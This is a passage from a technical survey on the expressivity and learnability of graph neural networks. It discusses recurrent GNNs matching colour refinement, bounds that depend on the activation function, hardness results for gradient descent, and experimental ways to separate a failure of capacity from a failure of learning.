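which in base 4 contains only the digits 1 and 3. If the first bit is 0, $x$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, $x$ is at least 3/4. The network can therefore read the first bit as $\text{clip}(4x - 2)$ and remove it by computing $4x - (2b_1 + 1)$.

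Sum aggregation breaks this code. If two neighbours each send the bit 0, encoded as 1/4, the sum is 1/2, whose first base-4 digit is 2. Nodes therefore send messages as ordinary binary numbers, with spare digits so that they remain readable after addition, and parts of the network translate between the two codes.

A node must also recover its neighbours' separate messages from their sum, so the nodes take turns sending. They first use about $n^2$ rounds to find the largest value that any node still has to send. Only the nodes with that value then send it, together with a 1, so each neighbour can divide the sum by the number of senders. Since there may be $n$ different values, one step of colour refinement takes on the order of $n^3$ rounds.

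The messages have a fixed length of $3kn^4$ bits, where $k$ is the length of the longest node feature. For $k = 1$, this is 243 bits in a graph of three nodes and 480,000 in a graph of 20, whereas a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. Rosenbluth gives a running-time overhead of $O(n^{10}k^2)$, and $n^{10}$ is about $10^{13}$ for 20 nodes. No proof rules out a more efficient construction, and Rosenbluth leaves open whether one exists.

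An earlier proof that one recurrent layer can match colour refinement needed a weight with infinitely many digits. Rosenbluth and Grohe's weights are ordinary fractions, but the values the network computes still need more and more digits as graphs grow. Small errors soon ruin the computation, because removing a digit from $x$ multiplies any error in it by 4. After nine removals, an error of one millionth exceeds 1/4, the gap between the numbers that start with 0 and those that start with 1. Rounding $x$ cannot correct the error, because the later digits contain data.

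The recurrent GNNs that extrapolate after training on small graphs almost certainly do so differently from the networks that the proof constructs. By the theorem, recurrent GNNs that receive $n$ can express every computable target that message passing allows, so expressivity cannot explain why training succeeds on some of these targets and fails on others.

### Smooth activation functions

Whether a uniform solution exists can also depend on the activation function. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto prove that sum GNNs with the sigmoid or tanh cannot express all GC2 queries uniformly. Their theorem covers a wide class of bounded smooth functions that approach their limits faster than the inverse of any polynomial.

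The query in their proof is whether all of a node's neighbours have at least two neighbours. The test graphs are trees whose root has $m$ children. All but one of the children have $k$ leaves each, and the last has either one leaf, which makes the answer yes, or none, which makes it no.

A clipped network can make all the ordinary children send exactly 0, so the exceptional child still affects the root's sum however many others there are. A sigmoid network cannot do this for every $k$, because the ordinary children's total grows with $m$ and pushes the root's sigmoid so close to its limit that the exceptional child makes almost no difference. For large enough $k$ and $m$, the outputs on the two trees become arbitrarily close.

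The sigmoid and tanh do almost as well if the network may grow slightly with the largest degree $\Delta$. For a query of depth $q$, a tanh network needs layers of size at most

$$\big(9 + 4\log_2(2 + \log_2(\Delta + 2))\big)\,q.$$

The table gives the size bound as a multiple of $q$.

| Activation | $\Delta = 100$ | $\Delta = 10{,}000$ | $\Delta = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| clip | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| tanh or sigmoid | 21.5 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
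| arctan | 33.4 | 56.5 | 114.6 |

The construction combines a few tanh units into a function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and is flat at both points. Applying it to a value that is $e$ away from 0 or 1 leaves an error of at most about $1.1e^2$. Three applications reduce an error of 0.1 to 0.011, then 0.00013, then 0.00000002. The errors of a million neighbours then add up to only 0.02. With arctan, the function is not flat at 0 and 1 and each application shrinks the error only by a constant factor, so the network needs many more applications.

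Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto tested constructed networks on the trees from their proof, using the query above and a second query that involves colours. The clipped network's outputs on the two trees always differed by exactly 1. An arctan network that applied its activation up to eight times per layer had trouble separating trees with more than 1,500 nodes. With ten applications per layer for the first query and twelve for the second, the difference stayed close to 1 on trees of up to 4,000 nodes. Their impossibility theorem does not strictly cover arctan, which approaches its limits only at the rate $1/x$.

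Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto also trained sigmoid and clipped networks on the same two queries, using 3,750 random graphs of 50 to 2,000 nodes with an average degree of 5. On 1,250 test graphs, the errors were similar, though slightly lower for the sigmoid networks. They conclude that better uniform expressivity doesn't necessarily make a query easier to learn.

This experiment does not test size generalisation, because the test graphs had the same range of sizes as the training graphs. The first query may also have been too easy. If the graphs were $G(n,p)$ graphs, a network that always answers yes would be right for about 97 per cent of nodes.

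The size bounds nevertheless suggest that strict uniformity is too demanding in practice, since a tanh network for a billion neighbours is only about a third larger than one for a hundred. A network trained on small graphs might still not use the extra capacity, because with few neighbours it can fit the data without suppressing errors so strongly. The repeated steps also produce large gradients, which Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto suspect make such networks harder to train.

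### Small networks that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent can fail to learn a function even when a small network can compute it. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le et al., 2024) proves this for GNNs with a single message-passing layer. The targets are parity functions, each with its own set $S$ of degrees, that output whether the number of nodes with degree in $S$ is odd or even. A GNN with $O(n^2)$ weights can compute any of these targets on graphs with $n$ nodes.

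The theorem treats gradient descent as a series of statistical queries, each of which asks for an average over the data and receives an answer accurate to within $\tau$. A gradient is an average of this kind. On random graphs with edge probability 1/2, two different parities agree on about half of the graphs, so an average reveals almost nothing about which set $S$ is the right one. Learning the target to within a small error takes at least on the order of

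$$\tau^2 \exp\big(n^{\Omega(1)}\big)$$

queries, which grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

In another example, the failure is clearly due to gradient descent and not the data. Kiani and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for learning certain polynomials that have few terms and respect the symmetry of the inputs, and show that gradient descent on squared error cannot learn them efficiently.

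The result on parities has limited bearing on size generalisation. Its networks grow with $n$, and no single ReLU GNN computes these parities at every size, as the star-graph example showed for the parity of $k$. The bound also concerns learning an unknown member of a huge family of functions, so it does not imply that any particular function, such as a shortest distance, is hard to learn. But it does rule out a general rule that gradient descent learns every function a small GNN can express.

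*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Gambling* (2025) studies sparse subnetworks of large GNNs. It proves that some of them, with "trainable" weights, can separate every pair of graphs in a dataset that colour refinement separates. In the proof, "trainable" means that gradient descent updates the weights, so the result does not show that training brings them to the right values.

### Learning an algorithm one instruction at a time

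Nerem and colleagues prove that a network with a low enough regularised loss carries out Bellman–Ford, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a loss. Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, point out this gap and prove a result that also covers training. Their result applies to breadth-first search, Bellman–Ford and any other algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages with their neighbours, as long as memory and degrees are bounded.

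Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train on the algorithm's local instructions instead of on graphs. Each instruction, such as "if this bit is set, copy the message into that slot", is written as a string of bits. They train many MLPs on the same list of instructions from different random starting weights, and the GNN uses the average of their outputs at every node. In the idealised neural tangent kernel regime, the result of training has a closed form, which they use to show that a large enough group of MLPs executes every instruction correctly with high probability.

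A step function turns the outputs into exact zeros and ones before each exchange of messages, so small errors disappear in every round instead of accumulating as they would in the digits of Rosenbluth and Grohe's numbers. Each node also writes to its own slot in the message, so a sum over neighbours does not mix their bits. This requires $D^2 + 1$ slots if nodes have at most $D$ neighbours.

One experiment compared this design with altered versions. In complete graphs of 3 to 15 nodes, all nodes but one started with a three-bit message that the remaining node had to receive. The full design was always correct. Accuracy fell as the number of nodes grew when the step function was removed or applied after the sum instead of before it.

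The number of MLPs that the theory requires grows with $D^4$ and with the square of the message length, and reaches the thousands even when either is a single digit. The experiments therefore cover only message flooding, in which a message spreads through the graph until every node has it. On trees of seven nodes, accuracy reached 100 per cent with far fewer MLPs than the theory requires.

For message flooding, the guarantee covers graphs with any number of nodes, although the bound on the number of MLPs grows with $\log n$. This growth may be unnecessary, because a node has only finitely many possible states, and a group of MLPs that handles all of them correctly works on graphs of every size. The other algorithms give each node a unique identifier, so the number of bits limits the size of the graph.

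This is the clearest case in which training provably reaches an exact solution. But the training set already contains the algorithm, so the result does not show that a network can learn an algorithm from small graphs and their answers.

### Telling a failure of capacity from a failure of learning

In a teacher–student experiment, we know before training that the student can copy the teacher, so a lack of capacity cannot explain any error. A proof that supplies explicit weights also rules out that explanation. In Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto's experiment, for example, the clipped networks can answer both queries perfectly with the right weights, so any error left after training was a failure of learning.

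A low training loss is little help here, because networks can memorise. When Maskey and colleagues broke the link between graphs and labels in three molecular datasets, the training loss still fell to zero, but the test error rose sharply. A high training loss is more informative, though it can also result from failed optimisation. For the networks of Wittig and colleagues that were not given the source node, a proof confirms that the architecture was the cause.

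Random weights are a poor test of capacity. *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management* (2026) proves that some architectures can find records that describe the same thing and others cannot. With random weights, the paper's deeper constructions showed no visible difference between the architectures, which is consistent with the theorems because they only state that suitable weights exist. After training on random graphs with 60 entities, a difference appeared, but it was smaller than the theorems might suggest. The weaker networks partly succeeded by using degree patterns that happened to correlate with the duplicates.

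Starting training at the constructed weights is a more direct test, but it shows little on its own. If the constructed network fits every training example exactly and the loss has no penalty, the gradient is zero and the weights do not move, whether or not training could have found them from a different starting point.

The test becomes useful if the experimenter first changes the weights slightly. In the node-counting example, suppose we move the correct weights $w = 1$, $b = 0$ to $w = 1.01$, $b = 0.1$ and train on graphs of 20 nodes. Gradient descent stops at about $w = 0.995$, $b = 0.099$, which fits the training data perfectly but outputs 995.1 for a graph of 1,000 nodes. With training graphs of 10 and 50 nodes, gradient descent returns to the correct weights. If a network does not return, the training data and the loss do not determine the solution, and a better optimiser would not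 help.

If the constructed network has a lower regularised loss than the trained one, the optimiser failed to find a better solution. If the trained network has the lower loss but fails on large graphs, the objective itself ranks the wrong network higher, as happened with the hand-built LSTM. Nerem and colleagues effectively made this comparison on graphs when they checked their trained networks' loss against the lowest possible loss.

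Training with different random seeds can also help tell a lack of capacity from a failure of learning. If even one run succeeds, the architecture has enough capacity for the sizes tested, but if every run fails, either capacity or learning could be at fault. The uneven results with an L2 penalty on shortest paths therefore point to a problem with learning.

No published experiment seems to have trained a GNN from a perturbed copy of the weights in an expressivity proof. GPS and the function $h$ would be a good first test, because the construction needs only one attention head with weights no larger than 3. If the perturbed network returned to a solution that is accurate at 2,550 nodes, the random starting point probably caused the original failure. If training instead led to weights that fit graphs of up to 60 nodes but not larger ones, the training graphs would be the more likely cause.
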